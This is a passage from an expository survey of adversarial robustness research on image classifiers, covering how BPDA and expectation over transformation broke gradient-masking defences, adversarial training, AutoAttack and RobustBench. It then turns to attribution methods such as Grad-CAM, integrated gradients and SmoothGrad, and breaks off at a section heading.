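One of the ICLR papers tested bit-depth reduction, which rounds pixel values to a few levels to try to erase small adversarial changes. Suppose a defence rounds each value to the nearest of eight levels between 0 and 1, spaced 1/7 apart, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. Pixel values of 0.525 and 0.535 both become 0.571. Because a tiny change to the input usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, the derivative of the rounding step is zero except at the jumps between levels, where it does not exist. Backpropagation multiplies the classifier's gradient by this zero, so the attacker gets no useful gradient.

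Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) uses the real rounding step on the way forward and a smooth substitute on the way back. Rounding leaves an image roughly unchanged, so the simplest substitute is a step that leaves it exactly unchanged, which has a derivative of 1. With g for the rounding step and f for the classifier, the attacker uses

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇ₓ f(x), evaluated at the rounded image g(x)

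If this gradient indicates that the pixel should be darker, the attacker lowers it from 0.525 in steps of 0.01. The first two steps don't affect the classifier. The third takes the value to 0.495, which rounds to 0.429, so a total change of 0.03 lowers the classifier's input by 0.143. Most pixels are too far from a threshold to cross it within a budget of 0.031. If the values are evenly spread, about 22% can cross in the direction the attacker wants, and the average change in the classifier's input across all pixels is still 0.031. Rounding therefore concentrates the attack on fewer pixels without making it weaker overall.

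The rounding step would also make a saliency map like those of Simonyan and colleagues completely black, even though the classifier behind it had not changed.

BPDA works for any layer if the attacker can find a differentiable function that resembles it. The substitute makes each step slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more iterations. Athalye and colleagues found that the attack must use the real layer on the forward pass. When they used the substitute in both directions, the attack was many times less effective against one defence and useless against another.

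For randomized defences they used expectation over transformation, a technique that Athalye had published with other colleagues in 2017. The attacker looks for a change that works on average over the random transformations t, and uses the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))]

At each step, the attacker runs the defence several times, averages the gradients and moves the input in that direction. Ten runs per step were enough to defeat stochastic activation pruning, which randomly sets some of a network's activations to zero. The defence had originally been tested only against an attack that takes a single step along the gradient.

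Another defence resized each image from 299 pixels across to a random size of up to 330, then padded it with zeros to 331. Its designers had tried an attack on a small, fixed set of resizing and padding patterns, which reduced accuracy to 32.8%, and dismissed an attack on a larger set as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues used expectation over transformation to reduce accuracy to zero, even when they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier in all ten runs.

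Reparameterization is a way to attack defences that clean an image with a long optimization loop before classifying it. If g is the cleaning step, the attacker looks for a function h whose outputs g leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z). The attacker then writes the image as x = h(z) and searches over z, which avoids differentiating through the loop. Defense-GAN is one such defence. It uses a generator, a network trained to turn a list of numbers into a picture of a digit, and replaces each input with the closest picture the generator can make. An attacker can search among the generator's own pictures, since a perfect version of the defence would return them unchanged.

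### Results for the nine defences

The table shows accuracy under attack. The first seven rows give each defence's result without additional adversarial training. The attack budget was 0.031 under the L-infinity norm, except that the papers on input transformations and Defense-GAN used the L2 norm, and cascade adversarial training had a budget of 0.015.

| Defence | How it works | Gradient problem | Dataset | Accuracy under attack |
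|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Crops, compresses or rebuilds the image | Shattered | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Detects attacks from an input's distance to its neighbours | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Randomly sets activations to zero | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
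| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards one that a generative model rates as more probable | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with a generated one | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 55% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Trains on attacks built against an earlier network | None | CIFAR-10 | 15% |
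| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | Trains on iterative attacks built against the current network | None | CIFAR-10 | 47% |

Athalye and colleagues only partly defeated Defense-GAN. Its search for the closest generated picture is imperfect, so it sometimes altered pictures that a perfect search would have returned unchanged. They switched to BPDA and succeeded on 45% of images. They also used BPDA against PixelDefend, whose designers had claimed 46% accuracy and dismissed a direct attack as too difficult.

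The thermometer encoding paper had reported 80% accuracy under a white-box attack when the encoding was combined with adversarial training. Adversarial examples transferred from another network reduced accuracy further, to 67%, which was a warning sign that the white-box attack was weak. BPDA reduced accuracy to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The network had been trained only against the paper's own weak attack.

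One of the seven is a doubtful case. Local intrinsic dimensionality is a detector, and its designers said they had not intended it as a defence. It also missed high-confidence adversarial examples that Athalye and colleagues had built against the ordinary classifier without considering the detector, a failure that has little to do with hidden gradients. Cascade adversarial training hid no gradients, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce its claimed accuracy, but the claim was modest. The training method of Mądry and colleagues keeps accuracy above 70% at the same budget of 0.015.

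### Why adversarial training survived

Mądry and colleagues had started from a definition of what a defence should achieve. For a classifier with weights θ, a loss L and a set S of permitted changes, they wanted weights that solve

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where E is the average over images x and their labels y. The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the permitted change that hurts the classifier most. The outer minimum is training, which adjusts the weights to make even that worst case harmless. If the loss is small at the true maximum for an image, no permitted change can fool the classifier on it.

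They approximated the inner maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD):

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The attack takes a small step of size α in the direction of the sign of the gradient. The projection Π then moves any pixel that exceeds the budget back to the limit, and the process repeats. The fast gradient sign method is the special case of a single step that uses the whole budget. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2 with a budget of 8, on a brightness scale of 256 levels, and started each attack from a random point within the budget. They trained the network on the resulting images in place of the originals.

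The guarantee depends on the attack coming close to the true maximum loss, which nobody can verify directly for a deep network. Mądry and colleagues looked for evidence by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of five images. The runs ended at many different adversarial examples, but their losses were tightly clustered and none was unusually high. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated examples with higher loss could still exist. They also cited Danskin's theorem, which implies that training on the worst-case images reduces the worst-case loss. Its conditions do not strictly hold for networks with rectifiers and max pooling, or for an attack that finds only an approximate maximum, but the loss still fell steadily during training.

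Two further experiments help explain why Goodfellow and colleagues had got less from adversarial training in 2014. At large budgets, networks trained on the fast gradient sign method learned to handle the narrow range of changes that attack produces, but had no resistance to PGD. Network size also mattered, because small networks trained against PGD predicted the same class for every image, even though they could learn the ordinary task. Mądry and colleagues explained the effect of size with a drawing in which a straight line separates two sets of points. If each point becomes a small square, representing all the permitted changes, the line cuts through some of the squares, and only a much more complicated boundary separates the two sets.

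On CIFAR-10, their wide network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. Accuracy fell to 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. It was 64.2% on seven-step PGD examples made against a separately trained copy of the network. Accuracy therefore fell further with more PGD steps, and direct attacks lowered it more than transferred ones, as expected when gradients are not obfuscated.

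Athalye and colleagues found no sign of obfuscated gradients in Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training. The method changes only the network's weights and adds no step between the image and the classifier that could break the gradient calculation. Their attacks fooled the trained classifier on about half the images, which matched what Mądry and colleagues had reported. Athalye and colleagues cautioned that other researchers had found adversarial training difficult on ImageNet, and that training against L-infinity changes gives only limited protection under other norms.

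### Thirteen more broken defences

The critique changed how researchers tested their defences, but later defences still failed. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reported in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no defence papers tested an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then chose thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and broke every one, finding that most were no more robust than a baseline model. The researchers chose papers that illustrated different ideas, so the sample does not give the failure rate for the whole field, but they reported every defence they initially selected.

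Athalye and colleagues had needed new techniques in 2018, but by 2020 the necessary tools were well known. Many researchers tested their defences by reusing an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier one, without redesigning it. Tramèr and colleagues also found attacks that maximized the wrong quantity, so even a perfect optimizer would not have fooled the classifier. The attacks Tramèr and colleagues designed were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. When a defence had many parts, they looked for the one or two that mattered and attacked those.

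One of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Small changes to the image then alter which activations are kept, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient becomes useless, as its designers intended. A major conference accepted the paper, which offered obfuscated gradients as the defence, two years after Athalye and colleagues had described such gradients as a false sense of security.

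Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no single attack would have broken all thirteen defences, and that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". If they are right, an expert has to design an attack for each new defence, and readers have no quick way to compare the published robustness figures of two defences.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

A month later, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed a standard test that needs no tuning. Croce and Hein had found that PGD often fails for two reasons. The first is its fixed step size. Their version starts with large steps and checks at intervals whether the loss is still rising. If it isn't, the attack halves the step size and restarts from the best point so far. The second is the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient vanishes when logits are very large, as it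 had with defensive distillation. They found the same flaw in a 2019 CIFAR-10 model, and dividing its logits by a constant was enough to make PGD work.

They replaced the cross-entropy loss with one that ignores the scale of the logits:

DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the correct class has a logit of 5 and the next two have 3 and 1, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves the loss at −0.5.

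Croce and Hein's package, AutoAttack, combines two versions of the improved PGD, one for each loss, with two existing attacks. One of these, Square Attack, is a black-box method that does not use gradients, so gradient masking cannot stop it. They ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it found a lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. They proposed it as a minimum test for any new defence, and did not claim that passing it proved a defence sound.

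Croce and other researchers then built RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack. They agreed with Tramèr and colleagues that adaptive attacks cannot be standardized, but argued that a standard attack estimates robustness accurately if the leaderboard restricts the kinds of model it accepts. RobustBench therefore excludes classifiers that use randomness or run an optimization loop while classifying, two of the designs that had obfuscated gradients in 2018. Researchers can also submit stronger attacks on listed models, which the *RobustBench* paper describes as a safeguard against defences that merely adapt to AutoAttack.

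The safeguard has been necessary. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of k-winners-take-all to 18.50%, and running two of AutoAttack's component attacks for longer reduced it to 7.40%. MeanSparse, a more recent method, suppresses small variations in the activations of a network that is already robust. It scored 75.28% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, which would have put it first. An attack using BPDA then lowered the figure to 73.10%, slightly below the 73.71% that RobustBench lists for the same network without MeanSparse.

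### Image robustness in 2026

The networks at the top of the leaderboard get their robustness from adversarial training. The next table lists the best CIFAR-10 entry for selected publication years, measured by its lowest accuracy under any known attack with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The figures are from RobustBench as of April 2026.

| Year | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy | Extra training images |
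|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.04% | None |
| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% | Yes |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% | Yes |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 50 million synthetic |
| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 300 million synthetic |

An undefended network scores 0%. The entry for Mądry and colleagues has dropped to 79th place, but their 2017 claim has held up better than most from that period. After almost a decade of stronger attacks, the network's robust accuracy is still within two percentage points of the 45.8% they reported.

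Progress on the leaderboard has since stalled. In July, Bunzel (2026) noted in *VanillaBench* that the leaderboard's newest model dated from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed the 2024 record holder first. For the harder datasets, Bunzel gives top scores of 44.78% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 62.12% on ImageNet at a smaller budget of 4/255. These scores are probably a little high. They come from MeanSparse models tested only with AutoAttack, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* lists other models first on both datasets.

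The leaderboard also leaves out some of the strongest work. Wang (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, reported that adversarial training on DataComp-1B, a collection of about a billion images from the web, beat the previous ImageNet record by 11.4 percentage points under the L-infinity norm. The earlier record was close to 60%, so the new figure is about 71%. The gains under the L2 and L1 norms were 14.2 and 12.9 points. (The L1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes.)

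Larger scale may not be enough, even on small images. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) examined how robustness grows with model size, data and computing power, and set that year's record on CIFAR-10. It predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, and estimated that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors then available. People also scored only about 90% on the attacked images, because roughly one image in ten no longer fitted its original label. A person would misclassify those images too, so they are not adversarial examples in the usual sense. The human test was small and the computing estimate is a long extrapolation, but the finding about labels suggests that 100% is the wrong target when attacks can change images by this much.

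Robust models are still less accurate than ordinary ones on ordinary images. Bunzel compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones on four benchmarks. The average gap to the best ordinary classifier ranged from 7.7 to 29.5 percentage points. That comparison overstates how much accuracy is lost to robustness, because the best ordinary classifiers often have better architectures. Among models with exactly the same architecture, the average gap was between 4.0 and 14.0 points.

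*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, a May 2026 paper on deployed systems, described "a persistent cycle of proposed defenses being subsequently broken by adaptive attacks". It concluded that no available defence was satisfactory for systems that handle both images and text. It acknowledged that adversarial training works, but argued that the method does not carry over from one threat model to another and scales poorly with model size. Wang's results count against the claim about scaling, at least for those who can afford the computing. Much of the work on attacks and defences has meanwhile moved to language models, where attackers search for wording that bypasses a model's safety training.

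The cycle of proposing and breaking defences has therefore ended only for small L-infinity and L2 changes to images, where researchers now have a defence that works to a known degree and a test that exposes most false claims of robustness. Outside those limits, new defences still fail much as they did in 2018.

### What the broken defences left unexplained

Athalye and colleagues recommended that researchers testing a defence state a threat model, make claims that others can check, release their code and attack the finished defence with full knowledge of how it works. They also recommended running several attacks and counting an image as correctly classified only if none of them succeeds on it. If one attack succeeds on half the images and a second succeeds on the other half, the defence has 50% accuracy against each attack but 0% against an attacker who can use both.

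None of this explains why adversarial examples exist, although several of the broken defences rested on theories about the cause. Goodfellow and his colleagues designed thermometer encoding to test the idea that networks are too linear. It turns a value of 0.66 into 1111110000. The code changes in jumps, which they hoped would stop many small changes to the input from adding up. Under BPDA the encoded network was no more robust than an ordinary one. This does not necessarily refute the linear explanation, because the number of ones still rises steadily with brightness, so a network that adds them up could be almost as linear as before. Athalye and colleagues, who broke the defence, did not pursue what its failure meant for the theory.

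PixelDefend was based on a different theory, that adversarial examples are improbable images which can be detected with a good model of natural images. Defense-GAN was based on a similar idea. When Athalye and colleagues attacked Defense-GAN, they found images that its generator could produce, that closely resembled real digits, and that the classifier still got wrong. At least some adversarial examples therefore count as natural under a generative model. This evidence covers only one generator and handwritten digits, and a generator may produce some digits that no person would write.

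Mądry and colleagues also found that some of the successful changes PGD found pointed against the gradient at the original image, and that the match between change and gradient weakened as the budget grew. This bears on the linear explanation, because a single straight-line approximation around the image cannot account for changes that point against the gradient. Their drawing of points and squares shows why a robust boundary has to be complicated, but not why ordinary training places boundaries so close to real images, or which patterns in an image a small change exploits.

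A robust accuracy of 44% or 74% does not answer those questions either, because it measures how often a network errs, not why. In 2020 the RobustBench maintainers explained in their FAQ why robustness to small changes was still interesting. They mentioned security, but they also cited three interpretability papers that had examined the inner workings of robust networks.

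## Grad-CAM and integrated gradients: visualization turns to explaining single decisions

While robustness researchers were breaking one another's defences, most visualization researchers, who had mainly studied what a unit or a class looked like to the network, began asking which pixels of a particular photograph had led to a particular answer. This task, called attribution, means assigning each part of one input a share of the responsibility for the model's output. The gradient maps of Simonyan and colleagues were an early example.

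The papers that introduced the two most influential methods of the period explicitly described the shift to explaining single decisions. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, did not use images synthesized to excite a unit because these "visualize a model overall and not predictions for specific input images". A short version of the work, *Grad-CAM* (2016), had the subtitle "Why did you say that?". Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, wrote that most earlier work dealt with what a specific neuron computes, and that they would instead study the network's behaviour on a specific input. Some researchers, including Olah and Schubert (2017) in *Feature Visualization*, still generated images to find out what a network or its parts respond to.

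### Why the question changed

One reason was demand for explanations of individual decisions. Sundararajan and colleagues gave the example of a doctor who receives a diagnosis from a network and wants to know what in the patient's scan led to it. Selvaraju and colleagues wanted users to place the right amount of trust in a prediction. Governments were also interested. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, announced a programme on explainable AI in 2016. In the same year the European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation, which requires organizations to give people meaningful information about the logic behind certain automated decisions. Both came after the first gradient maps, so they probably strengthened the trend rather than started it.

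Attribution was also convenient because it works on any image, and on most trained networks without changing them. An attribution method produces one picture per answer, usually within seconds, while someone who studies a network unit by unit has thousands of pictures to look at and still has to work out which units mattered for that answer.

The third attraction was that researchers could score the results. Nobody has a list of correct answers for what units detect, but people had already drawn boxes around the objects in many ImageNet photographs, so researchers could check saliency maps against the boxes and compare methods by score. But this score measures only whether a map agrees with people about where the object is. Sundararajan and colleagues gave the example of a cabbage butterfly on a leaf, where their method also highlighted the leaf. If the network does use the leaf, a map that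 correctly highlights it scores lower than one that leaves it out.

### How Grad-CAM works

A convolutional layer outputs a stack of channels, also called feature maps, each a small grid that records how strongly one filter responded at each position in the image. In VGG-16, a standard ImageNet classifier of the time, the grids of the last convolutional layer measure 14 by 14. Selvaraju and colleagues chose this layer because its units respond to things like object parts and, unlike the layers above it, it still records where those parts are.

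Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) first gives each channel k a weight for the class c:

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j ∂y_c / ∂A_k(i, j)

Here y_c is the class score before the softmax, A_k(i, j) is the channel's activation at position (i, j), and Z is the number of positions. The weight is the average gradient over the grid, so it estimates how much the class score would rise if the channel became slightly more active everywhere. The map is then a weighted sum of the channels, with negative values set to zero by a rectifier (ReLU):

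L_c = ReLU( Σ_k α_k A_k )

Suppose that for "tiger cat" a channel that responds to stripes has a weight of 0.5, and one that responds to dog collars has a weight of −0.3. Where their activations are 4 and 1, the weighted sum is 1.7 and the map is bright. Where they are 0 and 5, the sum is −1.5, which the rectifier sets to zero, so the map is blank. Selvaraju and colleagues included the rectifier because negative regions probably belong to other objects. Without it, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the intended class.

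Grad-CAM generalizes class activation mapping (CAM), which works only on networks that average each channel of the last convolutional layer and feed the averages directly into the softmax layer. In such a network the class score is a weighted sum of the channel averages, and Grad-CAM recovers the same weights up to a constant. In other networks the weights come from a linear approximation around the given image. Simonyan and colleagues had made the same kind of approximation at the pixels. Grad-CAM makes it at the last convolutional layer, and the resulting picture looks very different because a 14-by-14 map built from averaged gradients cannot show the scattered bright pixels that make input gradients hard to read.

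To get the detail back, Selvaraju and colleagues enlarged the Grad-CAM map and multiplied it by the output of guided backpropagation, a method from *Striving for Simplicity* that discards negative gradients at every rectifier during the backward pass. Guided backpropagation draws sharp edges, but its pictures for "cat" and "dog" on the same photograph are nearly identical. The combined method, Guided Grad-CAM, produces a picture for "cat" that shows the cat's stripes and leaves out the dog.

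### What the tests of Grad-CAM measured

For the ImageNet localization test, Selvaraju and colleagues kept the part of each map above 15% of its maximum and drew a box around the largest connected piece. The numbers in the table are error rates, and c-MWP is a rival method that passes probabilities down through the network.

| Method | Localization, top-1 | Localization, top-5 | Classification, top-1 |
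|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient, VGG-16 | 61.12% | 51.46% | 30.38% |
| c-MWP, VGG-16 | 70.92% | 63.04% | 30.38% |
| Grad-CAM, VGG-16 | 56.51% | 46.41% | 30.38% |
| CAM, modified VGG-16 | 57.20% | 45.14% | 33.40% |

CAM still had the lowest top-5 error. It lost the top-1 comparison only because its modified network is a worse classifier, and a wrong class counts as a localization error. Among the images that each network classified correctly, the box was right about 64% of the time for CAM and 62% for Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM's advantage is that it doesn't require rebuilding and retraining the network. The input gradient may also be better at this task than the table suggests. Simonyan and colleagues had matched Grad-CAM's top-5 error in 2013 with an older network, though on different test images, so much of the score probably depends on how one turns a map into a box.

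The paper's two user studies used workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. In one, 43 workers saw visualizations made from photographs containing two kinds of object and identified which of the two each visualization showed. They were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation. The improvement over the older method is large, but guessing would give about 50%, so the visualizations were still often ambiguous.

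In the other study, 54 workers compared maps from AlexNet and the more accurate VGG-16, using only images that both networks had classified correctly. They rated the networks' relative reliability on a scale from −2 to 2, where 2 meant that VGG-16 was clearly more reliable. The average was 1.00 with guided backpropagation and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM. Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that the maps help people trust the better network. But the workers may have preferred VGG-16 because its maps were tidier, and the study had no case in which the less accurate network produced the tidier maps.

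Selvaraju and colleagues distinguished between a map that people can read and one that is faithful, meaning that it accurately describes what the network computes. To measure faithfulness, they ran Zeiler and Fergus's occlusion test on 2,510 photographs and compared the results with the maps. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Even the higher correlation is low for a method that people use to explain decisions.

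The best evidence that the maps are useful is that they helped find a fault in a classifier. Selvaraju and colleagues trained it to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search engine, and it reached only 82% accuracy on new images. Grad-CAM showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added pictures of female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images per class the same, accuracy rose to 90%.

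*Grad-CAM* also tested its method on an adversarial example, a photograph of a dog and a cat altered so that VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer", the dog's breed, about 10⁻²⁰. The Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still fell on the right animals. The paper first presented this as robustness to adversarial noise, then toned the claim down to "fairly robust" in its final version. This is an odd property to want in an explanation, because the network's answer had changed completely and the maps for the two animals did not reflect this. Neither version discusses how the alteration produced "airliner", the decision in the example that most needed explaining.

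### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues started from a defect in the gradient itself. It measures the effect of a tiny change, and a feature that has already had its full effect may have a gradient of zero. Their example is a network with one input and one rectifier:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so a gradient map would assign x no importance, although changing x to 0 would lower the output to 0.

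Their remedy is to choose a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of any signal, and add up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input. The integrated gradient for feature i is

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα

In the example, the baseline is 0 and the input is 2, so the path is x = 2α. The gradient is 1 while α is below one half and 0 afterwards, so the integral is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the change in the output.

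In general, the attributions of all the features add up to F(x) − F(x′). This property is called completeness, and it follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. In practice the program replaces the integral with a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that between 20 and 300 gradient calculations usually brought the total within 5% of F(x) − F(x′). Completeness lets a user check the arithmetic, but a correct total does not show that the method has divided it among the features correctly, since many other divisions have the same sum.

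They used axioms to justify this particular division because they could find no empirical test that distinguished a faulty attribution method from a faulty model or from the side effects of altering the image. If erasing the highlighted pixels lowers the score, for example, the map may be right, or the score may have dropped because the network had never seen an image with holes in it. So they listed properties that any attribution method should have. Sensitivity requires that if the input and baseline differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature receives some attribution. Implementation invariance requires that two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions, even if they are built differently. Plain gradients fail on sensitivity, while layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back layer by layer according to fixed rules,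 fails on implementation invariance.

Integrating along a different path from the baseline to the input would also satisfy these axioms, but would give different attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the straight line because it is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features equally. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) cite two other papers that give counterexamples to these uniqueness claims, and supply four new sets of axioms that single out the method within a class of attribution methods.

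SHAP, a rival method, also has good axioms. It divides the output using Shapley values, a rule from game theory that adds the features one at a time, records how much each changes the output, and averages over all possible orders. The two methods can disagree, for example on the function min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of zero for both features and the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3. Integrated gradients assign the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each feature one half, because the output rises only when the second feature is added, and each feature comes second in one of the two orders. Sundararajan and colleagues admitted that preferring one result to the other "seems somewhat subjective". Their practical objection was the amount of computation, since a picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features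 and far too many possible orders to try them all. They had a similar objection to LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's answers on many altered copies of the input and reads the importance of each feature from that model.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the path. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a black picture, which most classifiers score near zero. A black pixel in the input then has x_i − x′_i = 0 and gets no attribution, however important it is. They also warned against choosing a baseline by its score alone. A tiny perturbation can make a photograph of a microscope score zero for "elephant", but if that photograph is the baseline, the attributions will contain artefacts of the perturbation.

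The paper makes no other use of adversarial examples, but the formula would work equally well with an ordinary photograph as the baseline and its adversarial version as the input. By completeness, the attributions would then divide the change in the score among the altered pixels, showing how the attack had worked.

Like Grad-CAM, integrated gradients was most useful for finding faults in models. It showed that a question classifier treated the word "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. Sundararajan and colleagues also found a flaw in the architecture of a chemistry network after seeing that several atoms with different neighbours received identical attributions.

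### Gradient noise as a display problem

The input gradient of an ordinary ImageNet classifier looks speckled when drawn as a picture, with bright pixels scattered over the object and the background. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) thought the likely reason was that the gradient fluctuates over very short distances, though they allowed that the scattered pixels might really be central to the network's decision. To illustrate the fluctuation, they gradually added a tiny amount of random noise to a photograph and plotted the gradient at one pixel. The start and end images looked identical and the network classified every image in between correctly, but the gradient varied widely. They described such changes as "essentially meaningless local variations".

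SmoothGrad averages them out. It adds random noise to the image, computes the gradient map M_c, repeats this n times and takes the mean:

M̂_c(x) = (1/n) Σ M_c(x + noise), with noise drawn from N(0, σ²)

Smilkov and colleagues found that the maps looked best with a noise level σ of 10% to 20% of the brightness range, and that using more than about 50 samples made little difference. They inspected 200 random images and judged the maps consistently more coherent than those from plain or integrated gradients. They said that nobody knew how to evaluate such maps quantitatively, and that their explanation was a conjecture.

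The mean of the gradients is the gradient of the mean score, the same identity that Athalye and colleagues used to attack randomized defences. A SmoothGrad map is therefore an accurate gradient map of a different classifier, one that averages its scores over many noisy copies of the image. At a noise level of 10%, a typical pixel value moves by 0.1, about 13 times an attack budget of 2/255. The map therefore describes the broad neighbourhood of the image and gives little information about the small region where adversarial examples lie.

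A hypothetical classifier shows what smoothing can remove. Suppose each of 150,528 pixel values x adds 0.01x + 0.0001 sin(1000x) to the score. The gradient at each pixel swings between −0.09 and 0.11, so the map looks like static. SmoothGrad removes the swings and returns a uniform 0.01. But an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 2/255 can move every pixel to the nearest peak of its sine wave. This raises the score by about 15, more than the 11.8 available from the smooth part. The fluctuations are meaningless to someone looking at the picture, but they make up more than half of what the attacker can use. *SmoothGrad* did not examine how closely real networks resemble this one.

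That paper did mention the connection, in a paragraph about colour scales. A few pixels have far larger gradients than the rest, and Smilkov and colleagues wrote that Szegedy and colleagues had used this property to generate adversarial examples. The paper then recommended capping the values at the 99th percentile, since otherwise the map may come out almost entirely black.

They also found that training a network on noisy images made its maps cleaner, and that combining this training with SmoothGrad made them cleaner still. Goodfellow and colleagues had found that such training gave their MNIST classifier little or no protection against attack. The two groups used different networks, but their results together suggest that training can make a network's maps easier to read without making the network much harder to fool.

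Later work mostly kept the same view of the problem. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that the added noise and the gradient noise cancel out while the main signal remains. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes the remaining noise to SmoothGrad itself, whose samples often fall outside the permitted range of pixel values, and adjusts the sampling to avoid this.

### Attribution in 2025 and 2026

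Researchers still publish new attribution methods and still disagree about how to judge which are better. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from a survey of 105 works that every method depends on assumptions. These include the choice of baseline, path or way of removing a feature, and users rarely see them. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They also cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which would make some of the disagreement permanent.

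Later work has cast doubt on the localization scores that helped to establish Grad-CAM. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, tested 13 methods on eight networks, including several vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and have largely replaced convolutional networks. Grad-CAM and its relatives scored highest on the usual bounding-box test for convolutional networks and most transformers. But when they used masks that follow the object's outline, Nishankar and colleagues found that the high scores were mostly due to the bounding-box test having become too easy. Rankings from convolutional networks also did not reliably hold for transformers.

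Many researchers now measure faithfulness with insertion and deletion curves. They add pixels to a blurred image, or blank them out of the original, in the map's order of importance, and record how quickly the network's output changes. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) train a second network to produce maps that do well on this measure, and report better scores than existing methods. They acknowledge that this is worthwhile only if the curves measure something desirable, and call how to verify attribution maps an open question. Sundararajan and colleagues' 2017 objection, that a network may react strangely to partly erased images, also applies to these curves. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) examined one transformer that classifies breast MRI scans and found that the ranking of methods depended strongly on the details of the evaluation.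 It also warns that a map is not necessarily good because it looks plausible to a clinician.

Researchers also test whether maps stay the same when the image changes slightly. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, object that the usual tests largely ignore how the network's output differs between the two images. They want a measure that exposes the weaknesses of the attribution method "rather than that of the neural network". This is a sensible way to compare attribution methods, but it deliberately excludes the network's own instability, which robustness researchers study.

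## Sanity checks and attacks on saliency maps

Between 2017 and 2019, several groups tested saliency maps about as strictly as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner were testing defences. Some compared the maps with controls that could contain no information about the network, and others attacked the maps. Until then, researchers had mostly judged maps by eye or by whether they highlighted the right object. A method can pass both tests without describing the network, because most ImageNet photographs show a single object near the centre.

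### Randomized weights and shuffled labels

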